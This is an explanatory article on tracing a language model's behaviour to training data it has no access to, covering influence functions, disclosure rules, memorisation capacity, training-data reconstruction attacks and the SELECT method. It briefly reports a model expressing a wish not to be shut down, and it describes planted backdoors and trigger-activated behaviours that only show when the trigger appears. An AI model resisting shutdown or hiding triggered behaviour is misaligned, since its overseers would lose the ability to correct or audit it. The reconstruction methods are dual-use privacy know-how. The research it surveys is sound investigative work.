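# Tracing a model's behaviour to its training when the training data is unavailable

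## What tracing a behaviour to unseen training data means

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples made a machine learning model behave as it does. When a chatbot makes a false claim or insults someone, an investigator may want to find the training texts without which it would have answered differently. The standard methods require a full copy of the training data. Most publicly downloadable language models are released without it, so the investigator has to infer which texts were responsible from the finished model.

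A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train these weights in stages. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens, much of it web text, and after every batch an optimiser adjusts the weights a little to make the token that actually came next more probable. Finetuning is further training on far less data, sometimes only a few thousand sample conversations, and developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. The base model is the model before the finetuning under study.

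Each change to the weights during training comes from a gradient. The loss on a training example is a number that is high when the model gave the example's text a low probability. Its gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The finished weights are therefore the starting weights plus the sum of many small steps, and the weights file contains only that total.

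Activations are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer while the model reads a text, so they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed. Some finetuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million in total, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000.

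A model has open weights when its developer has published the parameters. Someone who downloads such a model can run it, read its activations, compute gradients and finetune it, but may still have no list of the data it was trained on.

### Attribution as a counterfactual

To call a training example a cause is to make a claim about a training run that never took place. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the claim as a function. Take a pool of n possible training examples and give each one an importance wᵢ, where 1 means that the example counts as normal and 0 means that it is absent. Let A be the learning algorithm, which turns a choice of importances w into a trained model. Let φ be a measurement on that model, for instance its loss on one test sentence. The behaviour, as a function of the data, is then

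f(w) = φ(A(w))

and the influence of example i is the change in f when wᵢ goes from 1 to 0 and everything else stays put.

Linear regression is a simple example. The pool is a set of points, A fits the line with the smallest weighted squared error, and φ is the error of that line on one new point. To measure a point's effect, we can delete it, refit the line and calculate the change in φ. Doing this with a language model requires another training run for each deletion.

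The definition covers groups of examples as well as single ones. If two documents teach a model the same thing, removing either one alone may change nothing, while removing both makes the behaviour disappear. A search for a single responsible example would then find none.

Training is also random, so two runs on identical data produce different models if they use different starting weights or a different order of examples. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that earlier methods could therefore predict only how a newly trained model would behave on average. Someone who asks why one particular model insulted one particular user wants to know what that model would have done if its training data had been different but its starting weights and data order had been the same.

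### Influence functions and the gradient dot product

Almost no one can retrain a model for every question. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that even an approximate check on one method takes hundreds of retrainings. Influence functions, a technique from classical statistics, use a derivative instead of retraining.

Suppose that training has settled at a minimum of the average loss, and give one example zᵢ a sliver of extra importance, ε. The minimum moves, and to a first approximation the weights move with it by −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ). Multiplying that movement by the gradient of the loss on the behaviour in question gives the effect on the behaviour. Per unit of extra importance, this is the formula that Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, takes as the starting point for current tools:

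influence of zᵢ on q ≈ −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Here q is the behaviour being traced, such as a prompt together with the model's answer. L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient, so ∇L(q) shows how strongly the loss on q depends on each weight, and ∇L(zᵢ) shows how the training example zᵢ would change the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks changes in directions where the rest of the data constrain the weights tightly and enlarges them where the constraint is weak. The small T marks a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A negative result means that more of zᵢ in training would lower the loss on q, so the answer would become more probable.

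The simpler method leaves H out and takes the dot product of the two gradients, ∇L(q)·∇L(zᵢ). It has a direct reading. One training step on zᵢ with step size η lowers the loss on q by about η times that dot product. Take a toy model with two weights, a behaviour with gradient (2, −1), and a step size of 0.01. A training example with gradient (4, −2) gives a dot product of 10, and a step on it lowers the loss on the behaviour by about 0.1. An example with gradient (1, 2) gives zero: the model learns from it, but nothing that bears on this behaviour. (The sign runs the other way from the formula above, so here a large positive number marks a helpful example.)

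Correcting for curvature improved predictions modestly in Nautiyal's measurements. He retrained a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) on random subsets of the data and correlated the predicted results with the real ones. The correlation was 0.641 for the corrected scores, compared with 0.586 to 0.597 for plain dot products.

For years, influence functions were a tool for small models. In 2023, Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* described using them on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence in these models followed a power law, with a small fraction of the training data accounting for most of the influence, but any single sequence accounted for only a little.

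Identifying which examples caused a behaviour is hard even for the developer, who has all the training data, because influence scores can be unreliable. *MAGIC* tests the scores by deleting random 1 per cent subsets of the data and comparing the predicted losses with the true ones. Existing methods reached a correlation of 0.25 on a small image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B, a language model that Ilyas and Engstrom trained on instruction data. Their own method, which differentiates through every step of the training run, reached 0.96 and 0.97 on the two models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effect of filtering or reweighting the data.

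### Where the method breaks without the data

Someone with open weights can compute part of the formula. The gradient ∇L(q) requires only the model and the behaviour. H is an average over the training data, but it can be estimated from other text with some loss of accuracy. The gradient ∇L(zᵢ) requires zᵢ itself, which even full access to the model doesn't provide. According to Nautiyal, the leading tools all make a dedicated pass over the whole training set to compute and store each example's gradient. His own tool avoids the extra pass by recording the gradients during training, which only the developer can do. The accurate method in *MAGIC* requires even more, because it has to work back through the original training run.

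An investigator can put some other text into the formula. The result is then a valid estimate of a different counterfactual, namely how the model would change if someone added this text to its training. A high score shows that the text could have produced the behaviour, but not that the text was in the training data.

The definition of attribution in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) leads to the same obstacle. The paper defines an attribution method as a procedure that takes a test point, a training set and a trained model, and returns one score for each member of the training set. Without the training set, there is nothing to score, and even the number of scores is unknown. Zhang, Deng and colleagues write that missing data will "largely (and more severely) break" the definition of the task. Their study reduces access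 to the model in stages, eventually to none, and trains proxy models to stand in for it, but it keeps full access to the data throughout.

They defend that assumption by arguing that attribution presupposes some knowledge of the candidate data, that many services let customers finetune on their own data, and that laws increasingly make developers disclose what they trained on. The second argument is sound for customers who study their own finetuning. The third depends on what developers actually disclose.

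### What developers disclose

Developers used to be more open about their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) attributes the change to competitive advantage and a wish to avoid liability. Some developers resist even general disclosure. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California on free speech and intellectual property grounds over AB 2013, a law that requires a general description of training datasets. By July 2026, xAI had failed to block enforcement in the trial court and had appealed, according to *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026).

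In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models, open-weight ones included, to publish a summary of their training content at every stage from pretraining to finetuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form:

- For each kind of content the provider ticks one of three size ranges. For text these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion.
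- It names the large public datasets, meaning those that exceed 3 per cent of all the public data of that kind in the training set.
- It lists the top 10 per cent of the web domains that it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller firms list fewer.
- It names any model on the market whose outputs it used as synthetic training data.
- For commercially licensed data it states only that licences exist and what kind of content they cover.

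The Commission leaves out the exact mix of sources and the individual works to protect trade secrets. The thresholds for naming a dataset are also high for attribution. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets, a dataset of 300 billion tokens could go unnamed. A few hundred finetuning conversations from a contractor would be covered, at most, by a sentence of general description.

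Companies were slow to comply. In March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The recipients included more than 30 companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

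By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 80 summaries for its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and listed another 46 models that it believed were required to have one. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C. Among models with open weights, DeepSeek-V4 received D+ for both, and the lab found no summary for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus received the best grades.

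Better marks would not fix the definition of attribution. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, warns that many people in AI governance may not appreciate how little these mandates produce, since the practices and rationales behind a dataset stay hidden. A summary does not supply the training examples behind a behaviour, but it can help an investigator assemble a candidate corpus, a body of text to obtain and search that may or may not contain them.

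### The questions that remain

Without the training set, investigators put weaker questions to the model.

- Was this particular text in the training data? Deciding that from a model's responses is membership inference, which Zhang and colleagues name as the task people usually turn to when the data is out of reach. A confident yes shows that the text was present, and leaves open whether it had any bearing on the behaviour.
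- What was the data like? The answer might be a topic ("the finetuning set was about medicine"), a language, or the proportions of different sources.
- What training text can the model be made to give up? Extraction means getting a model to output text that it has memorised. It can produce real examples word for word, but only those that the model happens to have stored.
- What inside the model produces the behaviour? An investigator may find a direction in the activations that goes with it, and test the find by steering, that is, by adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes.

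The answers are easy to mistake for one another, and for an answer to the original question. Consider a cook whose soups are always too salty. A friend sees that she salts the onions at the start and the whole pot again at the end, and that the soup is fine when she skips the second pinch. The friend now knows the mechanism, but not where the cook picked up the habit. The friend then finds a cookbook in which every soup is salted twice, in the same order, but the cook may never have opened it. The cause was a summer in her cousin's restaurant; if she had spent it elsewhere, she would salt once. And if she had both worked there and read the book, taking away either one might have left the soup just as salty.

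Even with the full training data, it is easy to mistake examples that resemble a behaviour for examples that caused it. One task in *DATE-LM* hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and scores attribution methods on whether they can find them. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless set included polite refusals of toxic requests, which look like the unsafe examples but train the model to do the opposite. In some of the benchmark's applications, ordinary classifiers that don't estimate influence matched or beat the attribution methods. Nautiyal similarly reports that gradient attribution was no better than a plain comparison of internal representations at finding backdoors he had planted in training data. Planted examples tend both to cause the behaviour and to look like it, so a method can pass these tests by detecting only the resemblance.

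In other cases, training text influences an answer without closely matching its wording. Anthropic traced an answer in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared the answer's themes of survival instinct and humanlike emotion in machines, with less overlap in wording. Searching a candidate corpus for similar phrases would probably have missed much of what influenced the larger model.

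Since the true data is missing, researchers need another way to check a method's results. They commonly build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known unusual property, so that they can compare the method's results with the truth. They can also train a model on substitute data, chosen or written to reproduce the effect of the missing examples, and see whether the behaviour comes back. If it does, this shows that such data is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that the original developer used it.

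### What each level of access allows

How much of the model is available determines which of the weaker questions an investigator can pursue. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What the investigator can obtain | Questions this opens |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | Answers to any prompt, including questions about the model itself | What text the model can reproduce; rough guesses about topics |
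| Output probabilities | The model's loss on any text in hand | Whether a given text was in the data, on firmer evidence than outputs alone |
| Weights | Activations and gradients on any text in hand; steering; further finetuning | Which internal state produces the behaviour; whether a suspected text could have produced it |
| Weights plus base model | The weight difference and the activation difference | What the finetuning changed, and from that what its data was about |

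Commercial models behind an interface belong in the first row, or in the second if the provider reports probabilities. Some trained-in behaviours appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date. An investigator who has only the model's text and never types the trigger will see an ordinary model.

The last row matters most for finetuning. The weight difference is the finetuned model's parameters minus those of the base model. The activation difference is the same subtraction applied to the two models' internal states, at the same layer and position, as they process the same text. Both remove what pretraining contributed and leave what finetuning added. A published adapter is already a weight difference, so this row applies to anyone who has the adapter and its base model. The comparison helps little with pretraining, because the weights before pretraining are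 random numbers and subtracting them leaves more or less the whole model.

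## How much a finished model determines about its training data

If someone could recover the training examples from a model's weights, they could attribute its behaviour to those examples using the same imperfect influence scores that the developer would get. Recovery requires that training on an example leaves a trace in the weights, that different training sets leave different traces, and that someone can read the trace.

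### When an example leaves a trace

How much a training example changes the weights depends on its gradient, which can be close to zero. Suppose a network learns to sort pictures into two classes using the logistic loss, the standard choice for this task. A picture on the boundary between the classes has its gradient multiplied by 0.5. For a picture that the network classifies correctly with an output of 10, the multiplier is about 0.000045, so the picture on the boundary has roughly 11,000 times as much effect on the weights. Later training steps can also undo an earlier example's effect.

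Developers can deliberately weaken the trace that training data leaves in a model. Differentially private training adds calibrated noise, so that including or excluding any one example changes the probability of ending with a given model by at most a small factor. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) derives an upper bound on the probability that a reconstructed example was in the training set, however convincing it looks. Few developers of large language models train this way, so most models still carry traces of their training data, although the trace of any one example may be very faint.

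### Different data, same weights

Different training sets can produce the same model, even when the model has only one weight. Fitting y = wx by least squares gives w = Σxy / Σx², where the sums run over the training points, so any two training sets with the same ratio give the same weight.

| Training data (x, y) | Σxy | Σx² | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 4) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

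Someone who sees only w = 2 can't tell which dataset produced it, or even how many points that dataset had. The datasets don't have to resemble each other. For example, neither point in the last row lies on y = 2x. Deleting (1, 3) from the last dataset would change the weight to 1, but the other two datasets don't contain that point. The weight does show that the model learned to double its input.

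A gradient step loses information in the same way, because the optimiser adds up the gradients of a batch before it changes the weights. If the same model starts at w = 0 with the loss ½(wx − y)², each example's gradient is −xy. The batches {(1, 4)}, {(2, 2)} and {(1, 1), (1, 3)} all have a total gradient of −4, so with a step size of 0.1 they all move w to 0.4. An investigator who knew the starting weight and the step size could work out the total gradient from the new weight, but not which batch produced it.

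A large network gives the investigator billions of numbers instead of one, which can be enough to separate the training examples. Whether it is enough depends on the network's design. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two-layer classifiers trained to an idealised end point. The classifiers differ in their activation function, the function each artificial neuron applies to its weighted input. If this function is linear, the weights depend on the training inputs only through one weighted sum of them, however many neurons there are. If it squares its input, the weights depend on the training inputs only through a matrix of second moments (weighted sums of products of pairs of coordinates).

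Different training examples can produce that same matrix. Take two examples with equal weight and the same label, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their squared first coordinates sum to 1, as do their squared second coordinates, and their cross products sum to 0. The pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) gives the same three sums, so we could not tell from a network with squared activations which pair it was trained on. Cubes do distinguish the pairs, because the cubed first coordinates sum to 1 for the first pair and to −0.296 for the second.

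Shen and colleagues prove that when a network's activation function is a cubic or higher power, the weights almost always determine the individual examples that affected them. The proof requires that the examples be linearly independent and have length one, and that the network have enough neurons. For cubic activations and inputs with d coordinates, the minimum is d(d+1)/2 neurons. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates and so requires about 4.7 million neurons, which means the result doesn't cover networks of ordinary width.

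### How much a model can hold

A pretrained model is too small to allow full recovery of its training data. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight is a 16 GB file. There are far more possible 15-trillion-token corpora than possible 16 GB files, so under any fixed training procedure, a great many different corpora must produce exactly the same weights.

A model's usable capacity is smaller than its file size. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training small GPT-type models on random tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. The trained model's probabilities determine the fewest bits needed to encode that sequence with the model's help,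 and the reduction from 704 bits is the amount memorised. The total across the dataset grew as the researchers added data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only about 9 per cent.

For 8 billion parameters, this comes to 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit of capacity per 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues put the size of that corpus at about 7 TB, nearly 2,000 times the capacity. Their figure looks low, since it works out to less than 4 bits per token. The raw text would be about 60 TB at the usual four bytes or so per token.

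Finetuning data, by contrast, can be much smaller than the model's capacity. A set of 5,000 conversations of 500 tokens each has 2.5 million tokens, or about 10 MB of text, and the model's capacity is about 360 times that. Even an adapter with 40 million weights could hold 18 MB at the same capacity per weight, though the measurements cover only models trained from scratch. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison, noting that finetuning sets often take up less than 1 GB and that models can easily memorise the smaller ones.

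The number of bits a model can store per parameter is uncertain. The models in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million parameters, and the researchers call their estimate a lower bound because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from an experiment with random labels, and an earlier study of stored facts found about 2. At 0.78 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold about 0.8 GB, which is still far too little to store the pretraining corpus but far more than enough for the 5,000 conversations.

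Having room for the data doesn't mean that the model stored it. The models used to measure capacity were trained for a million steps, while developers often make only a few passes over a finetuning set, and they start from weights that already hold what the model learned in pretraining. A model may also have stored particular pretraining passages word for word even if the average for pretraining is low. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual samples until their capacity was full. When the data exceeded that capacity, models memorised less of individual samples and learned reusable patterns instead. The weights of a heavily trained model are therefore better evidence of what its examples had in common than of any single example.

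### Recovering images from small classifiers

The best evidence that people can recover training data from a finished model's weights comes from image classifiers. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) trained a network to separate animals from vehicles in 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, then rebuilt dozens of the photographs from its weights. They did the same with a network that separated odd from even handwritten digits.

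Their method relies on a theorem about where training ends up. Many settings of the weights classify all the training examples correctly, but gradient descent prefers some of them. As training continues, the weights approach, up to an overall scale, a stationary point of a particular problem: find the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with at least a fixed margin. Every such point satisfies the stationarity condition

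θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, xᵢ is a training image, and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. Φ is the network's output, ∇Φ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and each λᵢ is a coefficient of zero or more. The finished weights are a weighted sum of one gradient per training example. Every gradient in this equation is taken at the finished weights, so an attacker can compute it for any image. An ordinary training run also adds up gradients, but it takes them at thousands of intermediate weights that nobody outside the developer has seen.

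The theorem has several conditions:

- The network must be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks with ReLU activations, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones through, generally qualify if they have no skip connections and have bias terms only in the first layer.
- The training must use the logistic loss on two classes.
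- The optimiser must take infinitesimally small steps, and the training must continue indefinitely after the network has classified every example correctly.

Only the training images on the margin, which are those closest to the boundary between the classes, can have a nonzero coefficient λᵢ. The others drop out of the equation, so the method cannot recover them.

To recover the rest, Haim and colleagues started with 1,000 images of random noise, twice the true number, and assigned each of the two labels to half of them. They computed the right-hand side of the equation for these images and measured its squared distance from the real weights. They then used gradient descent to reduce this distance by adjusting the pixels and the coefficients, with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the allowed range. The 500 photographs contain about 1.5 million unknown pixel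 values, and the network has about 4.1 million weights, each supplying one equation.

The set-up favoured the attack. The researchers trained the network for a million passes over the data and started its first layer from unusually small weights, and they found that both choices improved the reconstructions. Other conditions mattered less, since the attack also worked on a network with bias terms in every layer and on networks trained with small batches.

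They also used the training photographs to identify the successes. A hundred runs with different settings produced 100,000 candidates, many of them noise, which were ranked by their similarity to the photographs. Someone without the training set couldn't do this. In a toy problem with 20 points on a circle, the researchers instead discarded candidates with small coefficients and merged near-duplicates, and they recovered all 20 points.

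Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack to more kinds of classifier. They reconstructed 101 images well from a network trained on 500 photographs in ten classes, compared with 40 when the 500 photographs were in two classes. They suggest that with more classes, more of the images lie close to a boundary between classes. They also recovered images from a convolutional network and from a network trained on 5,000 images. The largest training set in earlier work had been 1,000 images.

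They also derived a similar equation without the theorem, using weight decay. Weight decay penalises large weights by adding (c/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where c sets the strength of the penalty. When training has converged, the gradient of this total loss is zero, so cθ must cancel the summed gradients of the examples. Dividing by c shows that θ is again a weighted sum of per-example gradients, and this works for many loss functions. Developers commonly use weight decay on language models too, but they stop training long before the gradient of the total loss reaches zero.

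*ImpMIA* (2025) describes the attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. It uses the same conditions for the easier task of membership inference on a given pool of images.

### How much the investigator must already know

Haim and colleagues admitted that they could not fully explain their success, because the equation may have more than one solution. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, tested how much the result depends on the search's starting images. They searched from three different starting points for images that would yield the known weights when used to train a network.

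When the search started from the true training images, it stayed close to them. When it started from random noise, it ended in noise, yet training on that noise produced nearly the original weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise matched the weights more closely than the solution from the true images did. The search also returned its starting images when these were other CIFAR-10 photographs that the network had never seen, again with a close match to the weights.

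The method of Buzaglo and colleagues behaved similarly. When started from photographs that were not in the training data, it mostly returned those photographs, although it also produced one training image. Finding a realistic picture that fits the weights is therefore weak evidence that the picture was in the training data.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that the problem comes from the equations as well as the search. As long as the same neurons stay active, a two-layer ReLU network behaves as a linear model, and its weights record only sums, as in the one-weight example. An attacker can therefore replace a training point x with two points on opposite sides of it, split its coefficient between them so that their weighted average is x, and still satisfy the stationarity condition. Merging two points into their weighted average also works if they have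 the same label and activate the same neurons. When the training data doesn't span the whole input space, false datasets of this kind can be arbitrarily far from the true one.

In their experiments, they gave the attacker less and less prior knowledge. They trained a network on 500 points on a sphere of radius one and started the reconstruction from spheres of other sizes. All the runs fitted the conditions about equally well, but the more wrong the assumed radius was, the further the recovered points were from the true ones. In another test, they added a constant to every pixel of the training photographs without telling the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, they failed entirely.

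Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training makes these attacks less reliable, because false solutions can then lie further from the truth. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training gave better pictures. Both can be true if the attacker knows the pixel range, because longer training makes the equation more accurate and the known range excludes many of the distant false solutions.

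Knowing the length of each example helps for a similar reason. A point strictly between two others on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so an attacker who knows that all the data has length one can reject any split. The positive results of 2025 and 2026 rely on such assumptions. Shen and colleagues assume unit length. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses the change in the weights during training and assumes that the data lies on a sphere of known radius.

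Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, also assume a known length. They propose a threshold for the size of the network, equal to the number of examples times the number of coordinates in each, and argue that the whole dataset can be recovered when the number of weights is much larger than this. They tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, for which the threshold is 307,200. Their model, a fixed random layer feeding one trained layer, could fit all the labels with about 100 trained weights, but the reconstruction error fell only when the number of weights approached the threshold. At ten times the threshold, they recovered all 100 photographs. The method also performed well on deep residual networks.

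For images, these attacks need only modest prior knowledge, which an investigator would usually have. Pixel values have a standard range, and developers often rescale images in standard ways.

### Why the method does not carry over to text

The image attacks work by small adjustments. The attacker makes a pixel slightly brighter, checks whether the equation fits better, and continues in that direction if it does. This doesn't work for text, because a language model begins by looking up each token in a table and replacing it with a list of numbers, called an embedding. A token can't be changed by a small amount, so the lookup has no derivative, and Morris, Yin and colleagues give this as the reason the image methods don't apply. Trying every possible passage is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10³²⁷ different passages of 64 tokens.

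An attacker could ignore the table and adjust the embeddings directly. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the 2.5 million tokens of the finetuning set above would become about 10 billion unknowns, more than the 8 billion weights. The solution might also not correspond to actual words. A finite vocabulary excludes most of the in-between points that make the solutions for images ambiguous, but an attacker can't take advantage of this without a practical way to search.

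The stationarity condition may also not hold for language models. Transformers have skip connections, which break the homogeneity the theorem requires, and developers train them with more elaborate optimisers than plain gradient descent. Refael and colleagues leave such models to future work.

Morris, Yin and colleagues avoid the search by selecting documents from a large existing corpus instead of generating text. They choose documents whose gradients point in the direction of the weight difference. This makes the problem manageable, but the method can recover a training example only if the corpus contains it.

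## Inferring training data from changes in the weights

The weight difference is the sum of all the steps that finetuning took. If the weights don't move far, each example's gradient stays roughly constant, and plain gradient descent gives

θ_f − θ₀ ≈ −η Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the base model, θ_f is the finetuned model and η is a constant set by the step size. The sum includes each training example zᵢ once for every pass over the data. Someone who has both models can calculate the left-hand side exactly. The examples on the right are unknown, and many different sets of them would fit, as with the one-weight model that learned to double its input.

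The investigator can still compute the negative gradient of the loss on any text they have, called the text's update. If the update points along the weight difference, finetuning on that text would move the base model towards the finetuned one. SELECT uses these updates to pick documents from a candidate corpus, and WARP uses them to estimate the proportions of known kinds of text in a developer's training mix.

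### How SELECT chooses text

Morris, Yin and colleagues designed SELECT for someone who has both models and a large public corpus, and who knows how the developer ran the finetuning, including the optimiser. It works in five steps:

1. The finetuned model labels the corpus. If it is a news classifier, each Wikipedia passage gets the news category that the model finds most probable, however poor the fit.
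2. SELECT creates artificial checkpoints. A text's gradient can change direction during training, and the developer's intermediate checkpoints are missing, so SELECT takes evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two sets of weights.
3. It calculates each text's gradient at each of these points, for the last layer only, to save computation.
4. It compresses the gradients. The output layer of GPT-2 medium has about 51 million weights, so the gradients of 10,000 texts would fill about 2 terabytes per checkpoint. A fixed random projection reduces each gradient to 4,096 numbers and approximately preserves the dot products.
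5. It picks texts one at a time, aiming for a set whose updates add up to a vector along the weight difference.

The last step is needed because the texts with the best individual scores tend to resemble each other. Suppose a model has two weights, the weight difference is (3, 3), and the corpus contains three texts with updates (2, 0), (2, 0.1) and (0, 1.5). Their dot products with the weight difference are 6, 6.3 and 4.5. The two highest-scoring texts have nearly the same update. Their sum is (4, 0.1), which changes almost only the first weight and points 44 degrees away from the weight difference. If we replace (2, 0) with (0, 1.5), the sum is (2, 1.6), which is only 6 degrees away. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, rises from 0.72 to 0.99.

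The published formula doesn't do this. It asks for the set B that maximises

Σ u(x)·(θ_f − θ₀), summed over the texts x in B

where u(x) is the update. (The paper has the gradient here without its minus sign, which would favour texts that push the model the wrong way.) This is a plain sum of separate scores, so the best set of a given size is simply the texts with the highest scores, an approach known as top-k selection. Morris and colleagues justify the greedy search by calling the objective submodular, meaning that a text adds less the more texts are already in the set. In a plain sum, a text adds the same amount whatever else is there.

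The published algorithm has the same problem. After each pick, it adds the chosen gradient to the gradient of every candidate. This raises every score equally, so their order doesn't change. In the example, the first pick is (2, 0.1). The other two texts then score 12.3 and 10.8, so the algorithm again picks the redundant one. A greedy step helps only if it scores the direction of the running total and ignores its length, for instance with cosine similarity. It would then choose (0, 1.5) second. SELECT and top-k selection gave very different results in the experiments, so the code that produced them presumably includes a correction of this kind.

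### What SELECT recovered

In the main tests, Morris and colleagues finetuned a model on 10,000 examples, then used SELECT to choose 1,000 texts from a corpus that did not contain those examples. They trained the base model on the chosen texts and compared it with models trained on randomly chosen texts and on the original data. The classifiers were versions of GPT-2 medium, and the texts for them were chosen from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The two Llama models were trained to predict ordinary web text. Results for the Llama models are given in perplexity, which is lower for better predictions and would be 2 for a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half.

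| Task | Random choice | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 classes (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 classes (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, 2 classes (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT closed about 64 per cent of the gap between random text and the true data on AG News, 41 per cent on DBPedia and 33 per cent on IMDB. Plain top-k selection did much worse than random choice on AG News (48.0 per cent) and DBPedia (20.5 per cent).

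Much of this success comes from the labels. The finetuned model also labelled the random passages, and a new classifier trained on those alone reached 65.6 per cent on AG News, where guessing would give 25. Using the weight difference added another 14 points. An investigator could get the labels without access to the weights by giving the model the passages and recording its answers.

A simpler method, which chooses the passages with the lowest perplexity and ignores the weight difference, also came close to SELECT on the smaller Llama model, with 2.63 compared with 2.61 for SELECT. On the 3B model, SELECT had a clearer lead, with 2.30 compared with 2.76 for the simpler method.

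Morris and colleagues also measured how much the chosen texts resembled the true ones, using vocabulary overlap and optimal transport distance. The latter represents each text as a point according to its meaning and calculates how far the points of one collection would have to move to match those of the other. On the 3B model, this distance was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random choice. The passages with the highest perplexity scored 1.330, even though training on them ruined the model's predictions and gave a perplexity of 36. Vocabulary overlap was between 85.0 and 85.1 per cent for every method.

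The distance does fall when the selection includes true training data. In a separate test, it fell to 0.685 as Morris and colleagues gradually replaced a selection of 1,000 texts with real training examples. They suggest that the Llama scores barely moved because the corpus was already very similar to the training set. SELECT found useful substitute data in these tests, but the similarity scores don't show that it came closer to the true data than chance would.

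SELECT's results depended heavily on the corpus it chose from. For the AG News classifier, it reached 81.8 per cent with AG News articles, 79.2 per cent with Wikipedia passages and 36.3 per cent with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. From these results, an investigator could rule out film reviews as a likely source, but the gap of 2.6 points between news articles and Wikipedia is too small to settle which of them the developer used. The true source had a wider lead for the IMDB classifier, which judges film reviews. SELECT reached 75.6 per cent with IMDB reviews, 67.5 per cent with Rotten Tomatoes and 64.8 per cent with Wikipedia.

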